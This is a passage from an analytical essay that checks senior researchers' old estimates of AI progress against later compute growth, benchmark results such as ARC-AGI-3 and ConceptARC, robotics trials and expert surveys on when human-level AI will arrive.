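Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better the more computing researchers have. The largest gain comes from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. In these experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. At the amounts of computing in use in 2017, it was an estimated 77 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data also matters more at large scale. Extrapolation from the experiments suggests that these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

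If this is right, a researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1995 would have seen little benefit from it on the computers of the time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) infers that if training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) stopped growing, capabilities could eventually stagnate even while algorithms kept improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that Gundlach and colleagues tested small training runs and extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Epoch also suspects that better training data explains a large part of the gains.

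Hanson can hardly use this defence, because he has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which researchers cannot explore until hardware improves. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he writes that AI progress seems to depend partly on hardware progress.

### Economic doublings and calendar years

Hanson may mean his estimate as an amount of economic growth rather than a number of calendar years. In the same post, he converts it into doublings of the world economy. The economy doubles roughly every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. If brain emulations arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the last ten doublings would take ten months. On this reading, the veterans' answers measure how much the world economy has to grow before AI reaches human level, and "centuries" is how long that growth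 would take at today's rate.

This makes the forecast more flexible, but it does not answer Xu and Shulman's objection. Twenty doublings multiply the economy by about a million, and computing would grow by even more because hardware would also improve. Xu and Shulman read the passage as a sign that Hanson accepts these huge requirements.

As Hanson notes, the conversion also holds only if the relative rates of growth and innovation in different sectors stay the same, and for AI they have not. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, while the world economy grows by a few percent. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all. At the rates Xu and Shulman projected, an increase that large would have taken nearly 28 years.

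A forecaster who measures the past in computing would therefore say the field has gone through almost three decades of business as usual in about six years, while one who measures it in economic doublings would say less than half a doubling has passed. The veterans did not specify either unit, and the choice between them now changes the forecast date by decades.

### Whether the inputs will keep growing

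Someone who expects a long wait can accept that AI progress depends on computing but argue that computing will grow more slowly. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades than it had before. AI chip prices have not supported this so far. Epoch AI finds that the chips' performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, it would rise tenfold in less than six years, somewhat faster than Xu and Shulman assumed.

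The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it at about fourfold for the largest training runs over the last decade. On Epoch's figures, roughly three-quarters of the growth (measured logarithmically) comes from higher spending and a quarter from more compute per dollar. Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long, because the size of the economy limits it.

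According to Epoch AI, growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, its share of the new supply doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that this is possible for now because Anthropic and OpenAI use only part of the world's AI computing power and can take a larger share. Within a few years, their share may be so large that they can grow only as fast as total production. Investment in AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, so production could not accelerate much without dramatic changes to the economy.

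*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how long a slowdown in computing growth might delay AI progress, using OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing. In this scenario, AI systems that succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing growth continues as before. The delays are longer for harder tasks and for higher reliability. A four-year delay would matter a great deal to someone forecasting rapid advance, but it is far shorter than the centuries in the veterans' implied dates.

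A complete halt in the growth of training compute would slow progress more. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. By their estimate, fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 0.27 units of capability a year. They estimate that better algorithms add about another 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving, progress would continue at about half its present pace, and a twenty-year wait would become about forty years. The pace would have to fall by nine-tenths to turn twenty years into two hundred.

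This assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without more computing, which is doubtful if the best ones only help at large scale. It also requires a reliable figure for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing is needed to reach a given level of performance, and no such figure exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a gain of 2 to 6 times a year. Ho and colleagues estimate about 6, but their range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50, depending mainly on which family of models they use to estimate the value of extra computing. Epoch's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

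Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds an improvement of only 1.6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models that anyone can download, subtracts the effect of cheaper hardware, and gets about 3 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest training run that reaches each level of capability. Developers who reach a level later can have an advantage, because they can train their models on the output of earlier ones. A figure of 60 may therefore be right for how quickly others can copy an achievement but much too high for how quickly the best models improve.

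*From AGI to ASI* multiplies the gains from hardware, spending and algorithms into a single growth rate for "effective compute" of about tenfold a year, which it describes as conservative. This assumes that the three grow independently. If algorithms improve largely because training runs grow, a chip shortage would slow both. But Epoch AI observed that capabilities improved over the year before it wrote even though training compute did not grow much. It thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

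Progress could also speed up without more computing power if AI systems take over enough of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this case by holding hardware and the number of human researchers fixed. Progress then keeps accelerating only if AI can do a growing share of research tasks and becomes efficient enough to do them in large numbers. Across many runs of the model with different plausible values, progress kept accelerating in 49 percent. Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty over the outcome. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training new models or running experiments. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, that is the shortage that would matter most.

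## What has happened since in the subfields they judged

Hanson's respondents answered between 2012 and 2017, so anyone can now compare their answers with nine to fourteen years of later events. Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning covered 5 percent of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2012. At that pace, it would have reached 8.5 percent by 2026. The same calculation gives 33 percent for language using Claire Cardie's estimate and 15 percent using Henry Kautz's. It gives 7.5 percent for robotics using Jeff Legault's estimate, and less than 1.6 percent for robotic grasping using Aaron Dollar's.

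Nobody can measure these percentages directly, because the respondents never said what scales they were using. But if no scale that a researcher would have accepted in 1992 puts analogical reasoning at 8.5 percent today, the pace was not constant. Mitchell's 5 percent could still be right, since she was describing the twenty years before 2012.

Hanson asked about each field as people conceived it twenty years earlier, but most of today's benchmarks are much newer than that. A high score is therefore evidence against a constant pace only if the benchmark resembles what the field was trying to do back then.

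### Language

In the mid-1990s, language researchers wanted programs to translate documents, transcribe speech, extract facts from news reports and answer questions asked in ordinary English. Peter Norvig told Hanson in 2014 that deeper question answering still had far to go. Twelve years later, people ask language models almost any kind of question and get usable answers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in the mathematics of networks. The company is describing its own product, and a proof is an unusual kind of answer, but it is hard to think of a scale on which such a program has come only 15 percent of the way from the software of 1996 to a human reader.

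Reliability is the obvious weakness. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, combines a model's factual recall and its tendency to make things up into one score from -100 to +100. Tom's Hardware reports a best score of 54 in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), and takes this as a sign that even the leading models are far from consistently reliable.

The score of 54 is a poor guide to how far the model is from human level, though. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a model could score 54 by answering 77 of 100 questions correctly and 23 incorrectly, or by answering 54 correctly and declining the rest. Tom's Hardware gives no human score, and most people would probably do badly on a broad test of facts. Gemini 4 Carbon also leads Artificial Analysis's general index with 59, but that score is not a percentage of progress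 toward any goal. The index combines nine evaluations, and the firm has changed the set from one version to the next.

Cardie's higher figure of 20 percent is easier to reconcile with events. Someone who thinks a reader must above all be trustworthy might still say language is a third of the way there, although few people who use these programs for translation would agree. Kautz's 10 percent does not fit a constant pace at all. He might not have been surprised, since he told Hanson in 2016 that progress had picked up over the previous five years.

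### Analogies and abstract reasoning

Mitchell's subfield, analogical reasoning, has better measurements, partly because she has made some of them. Analogical reasoning means seeing that two situations share a structure, as in "cup is to coffee as soup is to bowl" (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Researchers have long studied it with letter-string puzzles, such as asking what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles in 1985, so they meet Hanson's condition about the field's borders.

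One team found that GPT-3 had reached human level on letter-string puzzles. Other researchers, including Mitchell and Martha Lewis, then altered the puzzles in ways that made no difference to people, and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on the altered versions. Both models are now several generations old, and the dispute matters mainly because it has come up again with harder puzzles and better models.

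#### What the grid puzzles measure

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In a 2024 competition, the best program solved about 54 percent of 100 hidden tasks, short of the 85 percent needed for the $600,000 grand prize. A preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then solved 76 percent of a different hidden set on a low-effort setting and 88 percent on a high-effort one.

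Mitchell and her colleagues wanted to know how models were getting these answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), they gave three reasoning models the 480 tasks of ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. With the grids written as numbers, o3 got 77.1 percent right at its best setting. People recruited online, who saw the grids as pictures, got 73 percent.

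GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without o3's training in extended reasoning, scored 14.6 percent. An expert who judged the field by GPT-4o would have had good reason to call it far from human level, but that judgment would have been out of date as soon as o3 appeared.

o3 looks less impressive when judged by the rules it stated. With access to programming tools, about 27 percent of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7 percent of people's correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also missed the intended rule in one task, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. It proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This happened to fit the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

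With tools, o3 answered 75.6 percent of the tasks correctly. Subtracting the answers with bad rules leaves at most about 55 percent solved in the intended way. The same subtraction for people gives between 54 and 68 percent. The range is wide because about 19 percent of the rules behind their correct answers were missing, unclear or otherwise impossible to classify. So people did as well as o3 or better, but this 2025 model was already close to them even by the measure that Mitchell's team thinks more appropriate.

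The models did much worse when given images instead of numbers. On images, o3's accuracy was 5.6 percent without tools and 29.2 percent with them. Much of the difficulty was in reading the images, since the models often misjudged the size of the grid. They also found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid (40 percent against 29.2 percent for o3 with tools), so accuracy alone understated their ability to abstract.

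The same team ran a smaller experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing the digits in ARC's published evaluation tasks with symbols such as "&" and "%". The change should make no difference to someone who has grasped the rule. In two runs, accuracy was 77 and 81 percent with digits, and 63 and 67 percent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original puzzles, it fell from about 23 percent to 17 and 13 percent. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the usual encoding.

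That is probably right, though unusual strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Either way, the model lost its lead over people without the shortcut, and its lower scores on the original puzzles are about the same as the 64 percent that people averaged on that evaluation set.

#### New games and a new model

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder reported at the launch that people had solved all 135 games and that every frontier model scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

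ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another. EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two results on 28 October.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it could also keep its hidden reasoning, and the software condensed long histories so that earlier work stayed available.

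Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent under the Standard harness, depending on how much effort OpenAI's settings allowed, and at least 96.7 percent under the Provider Adapter. The Standard score therefore seems to reflect Astra's note-taking as much as its ability to work out a strange game. OpenAI had made the same complaint in July, when retaining the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With those changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

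Scores also depend on which games a system plays. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system that scored 100 percent as early as July 2026, but it played the public demonstration games, which its developers could study beforehand. Astra's two scores are for a semi-private set.

Although people solved every game, a typical person may not be able to solve them all. In ConceptARC, at least one person gave the intended rule for 99 percent of the tasks, but 73 percent of individual answers were right. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that it did not.

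ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them mostly lacks.

#### Mitchell's position

Mitchell is still not convinced that models reason as people do. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she says the core of understanding is being reliable and "doing the right thing in a new situation", which she argues language models lack. In an older interview with Communications of the ACM, she said it made no sense to train a system on tens of thousands of examples if the goal was humanlike abstraction, because the essence of analogy is learning from a few.

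By that standard, the GPT-5.2 experiment supports her. Astra's result fits her position less well, because ARC-AGI-3 was designed to put models in new situations and Astra needed little experience of each game to play it well. Her team's published tests do not include Astra, so a fair next step would be to repeat the symbol experiment with it or disguise the games in a similar way.

Mitchell objects here to claims about understanding and does not give a new estimate of how far the field has come. Even if she is right about shortcuts, 8.5 percent could still be far too low for the puzzles on which her field tested its ideas. But grid puzzles are a poor substitute for analogy in ordinary life, such as a lawyer seeing that an old case resembles a new one.

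### Representing knowledge and explaining it

Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to two other subfields. One is knowledge representation, for which Murray Shanahan's estimate would have risen to 17 percent by now at a constant pace. In the early 1990s, much of the work in this subfield consisted of people writing facts and rules in a form of logic that a program could use. ARC Prize found that Astra itself turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track objects, positions and unfinished plans.

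A researcher in 1992 would have recognised this as progress and would probably have asked next about common sense, such as the fact that water spills, that people dislike waiting, or that a cup left near the edge of a table may fall. The games involve only basic notions such as objects and space, so success in them does not test most of Shanahan's subfield. Language models hold a great deal of everyday knowledge, but not in a form that anyone can inspect rule by rule, as researchers at the time hoped to do. The estimate of progress depends on whether one defines that as solving the problem or avoiding it.

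Thore Husfeldt's figure for explanations that people can understand would still be below three-quarters of a percent. Beger and colleagues provide an indirect test, since their models had to explain every answer. When the grids were given as numbers, the rule a model stated matched the grid it produced in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rules were in ordinary English, and human graders could usually tell whether they captured the right idea. Even allowing for how small and tidy these problems are, a figure below 1 percent seems too low for writing explanations.

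But people usually want an explanation to be true as well as readable. A rule can match the answer without being how the model found it, just as a person may give a respectable reason for a decision made on a hunch. The latest systems may even be getting worse in this respect. Astra's shorthand includes lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which mean little to anyone who has not studied the game. Its near-perfect score also came from the setup in which it retained reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

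If Husfeldt meant explanations that faithfully report how a machine reached its conclusion, his low figure may have held up fairly well. Hanson recorded only the name of the field, so it is impossible to tell what Husfeldt meant.

### Describing video in sentences

The 2012 video program that impressed Hanson wrote true sentences only about a quarter of the time, and seldom mentioned what mattered in the clip. Google DeepMind now uses its model Gemini 4 Argon to work out from video why a robot failed at a task, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Doing so requires picking out the event that matters.

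However, Infobae doesn't report how often Argon's diagnosis is right, and the poor results on pictures of grids show that models which write fluently can misread a simple image. Those results don't settle how well newer models interpret video either, because o3 is an older model and was tested on still images of coloured grids.

The 2012 evaluation would be worth repeating, because it measured the right thing before anyone knew which methods would succeed. A current model could describe the same clips, and new judges could answer the same two questions about the 2,247 pairings of video and sentence. They should also rate descriptions written by people, to supply the human level that Hanson's figures lack. Without that, even a score of 95 percent would leave some doubt, since people do not always agree on what was important in a scene.

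### Grasping and robotics

Dollar and Legault had both noticed progress speeding up by the time they answered. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that uses camera images and an instruction to control a robot's arms and hands.

*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96 percent.

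A 96 percent success rate may not be very good in a factory. If the rate is per part and each car needs ten parts, about a third of the cars would have at least one mistake. The rate may instead be for a larger unit of work. DeepMind describes the trial as a proof of concept and has not said how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or whether they kept up with the production line.

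DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow and handling liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over the previous model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. These are relative gains, so a rise of 100 percent could mean an increase from 5 percent to 10 percent.

The results for individual tasks in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, are more informative. Success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A person would succeed at any of these tasks nearly every time.

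DeepMind had released the previous generation of its robotics models only in July, when it announced a companion model that could plan tasks lasting several minutes (Google DeepMind, 2026). DeepMind itself wrote that manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging". According to *Gemini Robotics 2*, an analysis of DeepMind's chart by the software company eesel AI, a simple two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6 percent of the time. A five-fingered hand succeeded only 40 percent of the time with a resealable plastic bag and 36 percent when screwing in a light bulb.

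All these numbers come from the developer, which also chose the tasks. They measure something narrower than what Dollar's subfield hoped for in 1994, which was a hand that could pick up almost anything. Infobae reports that robots can now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months, but a new employee would learn to sort brackets in a few minutes.

At a constant pace, Dollar's estimate would leave grasping below 1.6 percent. That seems too low for machines that can close a toolbox, tie a bow and sort parts in a working factory, though someone who counts only human speed and reliability with unfamiliar objects might defend it. Legault's 7.5 percent for robotics as a whole is believable, because robots still can't do most of what people do with their hands, at least not as reliably.

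Progress has been faster than the constant pace implied by Dollar's estimate, but consistent with the pace implied by the other researcher's, even though the two were describing overlapping fields. Dollar's figure was so low that almost any visible progress would have exceeded it.

### Computer-assisted teaching

Wendy Hall estimated in 2013 that computer-assisted training had come less than 1 percent of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. At that pace, the field would have advanced less than two-thirds of a percentage point since then. A program that now taught even a tenth as well as a good human tutor would show far more progress than that, so her estimate is just as easy to overturn in principle.

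The field's aim in 1993 was for people to learn, and a language model that can solve every problem in a physics textbook may still be unable to teach physics. A student can receive a perfect solution without learning anything from it, and may even learn less because the model did the work.

The right evidence is a controlled trial that randomly assigns students to a program or a human tutor, gives both groups the same time, and tests them weeks later without help. Comparing the program with a textbook or an ordinary lesson doesn't show whether it matches a tutor, since a program can beat a lecture to two hundred people and still be far behind a tutor who knows the student. The trial would also have to run long enough for the novelty to wear off. A single session can't measure much of a tutor's value, which lies in getting a bored fourteen-year-old to come back the following week.

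Even a trial like this would cover only part of Hall's field. Training also includes practical skills, such as nursing or welding, where the instructor watches the learner's hands. Success at teaching algebra would not necessarily carry over to those skills.

### Where constant pace has failed

The table leaves out constraint satisfaction, where Kautz and Boi Faltings saw no distance left to cover. The second column extrapolates each answer at the pace the veteran reported. "Open" means the evidence above does not settle the matter.

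| Subfield, veteran and year of answer | Share covered by 2026 at constant pace | Closest evidence | What is still missing or untested | Did constant pace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 15% | Models answer open-ended questions and, according to OpenAI, prove theorems | Reliable facts | Failed |
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 33% | The same | The same | Probably failed |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 8.5% | o3: 77% on ConceptARC, people 73%; Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Intended concepts, pictures, open-ended situations | Failed on puzzles; no fair measure for everyday analogy |
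| Knowledge representation (Shanahan, 2012) | 17% | Astra writes its own rules for unfamiliar games | Common sense in a form people can inspect | No fair measure |
| Explanations people can understand (Husfeldt, 2017) | under 0.75% | Stated rules match the models' answers in 92–98% of cases | Whether the explanation is how the model found the answer | Failed for readable explanations; may hold for faithful ones |
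| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | under 1.6% | 93% at closing a toolbox, 36% at screwing in a bulb | Unfamiliar objects, fingers, human speed | Probably failed |
| Robotics (Legault, 2016) | 7.5% | 96% at sorting parts in a factory trial | Most physical work, independent tests | May still hold |
| Video in sentences (Hanson's 2012 example) | no estimate given | Argon diagnoses robot failures from video | A repeat of the 2012 test, with a human score | Open |
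| Computer-assisted training (Hall, 2013) | under 1.7% | Knowledge of a subject, which is not the same as teaching it | Long trials against human tutors | Open |

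## Whether senior researchers give later dates when asked directly

Robin Hanson's respondents gave fractions, which other people converted into dates. A researcher whose answer implies the year 2392 may well expect human-level AI in her own lifetime. Asking researchers for a date is the simplest way to find out what they expect. Several surveys since 2016 allow a comparison by seniority, and senior researchers give only slightly later dates, if later at all.

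### The 2016 regression

In the 2016 round of the ESPAI, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when respondents expected HLMI. That finding in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* rests partly on a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one trait while holding others fixed. The outcome was the logarithm of each person's median wait, meaning the number of years until that person gave HLMI a 50 percent chance. The traits were seniority, citations, gender, the region where the person studied as an undergraduate, and the version of the question he or she received. Leaving out most of the terms, the equation is

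log(wait) = a + b × seniority + …

Because the outcome is a logarithm, b describes a percentage change in the wait rather than a fixed number of years. The analysts measured seniority in standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical respondent is from the average) and estimated b at 0.097. Since e^0.097 is about 1.10, one standard deviation more seniority goes with a wait about 10 percent longer, such as forty-four years instead of forty.

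The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.131, so the 95 percent interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.85 to 1.42, which would turn forty years into anything from 34 to 57. The p-value is 0.47, which means that if seniority made no difference, nearly half of such surveys would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero by chance.

The regression provides little evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The median respondent had a career of only six years, and someone with twenty-five years may well be two standard deviations above the average. For a gap that large, the regression estimates that the more senior researcher expects to wait 1.21 times as long, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.03.

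These numbers are hard to reconcile with a much larger effect. When AI Impacts extrapolated from answers to the fraction question, the eight veterans' implied wait was about five times the newcomers'. Even at the top of the interval, a researcher would have to be more than four and a half standard deviations more senior than another to give a wait five times as long when asked directly.

Researchers collect citations as they get older, so it is hard for the regression to separate the effect of seniority from that of citations, which probably makes both estimates less precise. The citation estimate points the other way, towards a wait 10 percent shorter per standard deviation, and is just as uncertain. The equation also assumes that each step in seniority has the same effect. If opinions changed only after twenty years in the field, a straight line fitted to a young sample would mostly miss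 the change.

### A difference the survey did find

The 2016 data also show a large difference between regions. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving was 30 years away for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. For China and the United States, the two best-represented countries, the figures were 28 and 76 years. With other traits held fixed, studying in North America multiplied the predicted wait by about 2.9 (interval 1.9 to 4.3). The sample was therefore large enough to reveal a strong influence on people's dates, and it did not show one for seniority.

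The regional gap was smaller for some questions about nearer milestones. The Asian and North American groups apparently gave almost the same forecast for when machines could do a truck driver's work, 10.2 and 10.6 years. The paper's regional table lists these figures under retail sales, but they fit its overall forecast for truck driving, so the labels are probably mixed up. The two groups' forecasts for the automation of every occupation were more than sixty years apart. By 2023 the gap for HLMI had shrunk, with respondents from Asia expecting it 11 years earlier than everyone else.

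Region can also create a false seniority effect. If the older members of a sample had mostly studied in North America and the younger ones mostly in Asia, the older group would give later dates even if experience had changed nobody's opinion. The regression corrects for this, unlike a simple comparison of veterans with newcomers.

### Later surveys

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed a new sample of machine-learning researchers in late 2019. Their regression covers 289 people and uses years since the undergraduate degree as a stand-in for age. Older respondents expected slightly shorter waits, the reverse of the 2016 result, but the estimate was again not distinguishable from zero (coefficient −0.089, standard error 0.077).

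People who had studied in Asia again gave earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing their regressions to add that none of the significant results would survive a correction for testing many variables. Researchers make this correction because testing a dozen traits will sometimes turn up a link by chance.

An informal reanalysis of the 2022 ESPAI found little or no correlation between years of experience and HLMI dates, though the trend line rose slightly towards later dates with more experience. This counts against an old joke that experts always predict AI for about the time they retire. If that were true, the most experienced researchers would give the earliest dates, since they are closest to retirement.

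For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by time in the field and combined the forecasts within each group. They found no significant effect of time in the field or of citations. But the four groups contain 65, 36, 48 and 59 people, 208 in all, compared with about 1,600 in the comparison by region. The median respondent had only five years in the field, so the most experienced group probably consists mostly of people with well under twenty years. Their answers would dilute any unusual views among researchers with twenty years or more.

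The paper does separate out people with at least twenty years in their current field on a different question, which is how likely HLMI is to have extremely bad effects such as human extinction. The share who gave this at least a 5 percent chance falls with experience, from 58 percent of all participants to 54 percent of those with at least five years, 51 percent with at least ten and 48 percent with at least twenty. A similar table of HLMI dates would be more useful here than the four groups. The organisers have put anonymised answers from 2023 online, so producing one may not require a new survey.

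### How much the wording matters

Small changes to the question shift the dates more than seniority appears to. In 2023, the group given probabilities and asked for years forecast a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, while the group given years and asked for probabilities forecast it within 34. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both.

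The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2019. In 2019, fixed probabilities made the waits 43 percent shorter. (Zhang and colleagues write 57 percent, but their coefficient of −0.570 means that the waits were 57 percent as long.) Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so the ESPAI organisers average the two.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. The 2023 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest possible reasons, based on their experience testing the questions. People may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or they may take full automation to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone, despite the instruction to consider only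 feasibility.

The table gives each difference as the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one. The first two rows and the 2019 row come from regressions, and the others come from the groups' combined forecasts.

| Comparison | Year | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more seniority | 2016 | 1.1 (interval 0.85 to 1.42) |
| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | 2016 | 1.4 |
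| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | 2019 | 1.8 |
| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | 2023 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduate study in North America instead of Asia | 2016 | 2.5 |
| FAOL instead of HLMI | 2016 | 2.7 |
| FAOL instead of HLMI | 2023 | 3.9 |

The organisers assign the versions at random, so large groups of veterans and newcomers get a similar mixture, and wording does not bias a comparison between them. In small groups the mixture can be uneven. Among eight veterans, there is a 29 percent chance that six or more receive the same version, and this alone could make the group appear to expect noticeably later or earlier dates than it does.

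The problem is worse outside surveys, where an interviewer may ask a veteran when machines will do all jobs and a newcomer when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will arrive. If the veteran's date is seventy years later than the newcomer's, the gap may come entirely from the different questions rather than from any disagreement.

### Why fractions and dates disagree

Veterans' fractions imply much later dates than newcomers' do, but the dates people state directly hardly depend on seniority. The ESPAI's lead author noticed a similar conflict before the survey's first round. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) observed that researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, while the fractions Hanson had collected implied a much longer wait. She listed nine possible explanations.

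Hanson's small sample might have included too many researchers who work in slow subfields or are hard to impress. He asked in conversation, and his manner might have encouraged people to be modest or to agree with him. The people willing to estimate a fraction might also differ from those willing to name a date.

The ESPAI provides a partial test because it puts both questions in writing to researchers from the same venues. In 2023 the fraction question gave a median of 19 years to human level in the respondent's own area, while the direct question gave 24 years to HLMI. (Grace and colleagues' formula, as printed, does not subtract the years respondents had already worked. If they calculated the 19 years that way, the remaining wait is even shorter.) The two questions also gave similar results in 2016. Most of the conflict therefore disappears when similar people answer both questions, which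 suggests that Hanson's choice of people, with their long careers and particular subfields, was an important cause of the conflict.

Grace also considered that one of the questions might be too hard for its answers to mean anything. Similar medians do not rule this out, since two poor measures can agree by accident, and there are reasons to doubt both. The date changes by seventy years when "tasks" becomes "occupations", and two specialists in language can differ by a factor of two on the fraction, so neither answer is a firm opinion.

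Another explanation, which would support Hanson, is that asking for a date encourages the inside view and asking for a fraction encourages the outside view. The later dates implied by the fractions would then deserve more trust, because people who take the inside view tend to expect their own projects to finish much too early. If so, however, the implied dates should always be later than the stated ones, and in 2023 they were earlier.

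The remaining explanations allow both answers to be right. Researchers may expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI without much help from the rest. They may expect progress to accelerate for reasons that their estimates of past progress do not capture. Or they may use a different scale for each question without noticing.

To see how a change of scale could work, suppose a researcher says her field has covered 10 percent of the distance. She thinks of this as one part done and nine parts left, and expects that ratio to grow tenfold in each of the next two twenty-year periods. The field would then be just over halfway after twenty years and 92 percent of the way after forty. She may regard this as steady growth and report no acceleration, while Hanson's formula implies that her field needs another 180 years.

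These last explanations help most with veterans, whose two kinds of answer differ most. A veteran who remembers fifteen slow years followed by five fast ones can report a small fraction and still give the same date as a newcomer, because she expects the fast pace to continue. In 2016, most respondents at every level of experience reported acceleration. The evidence is indirect, though, because experience is measured as time in the field for one question and as years since the PhD for the other.

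Grace suggested testing both styles of question on events whose outcomes researchers could soon check. An organiser could ask some people how far a program has come towards passing a particular exam, and ask others when it will pass. A few such trials would show which style gives better forecasts.

### Experience, cohort and the year of the survey

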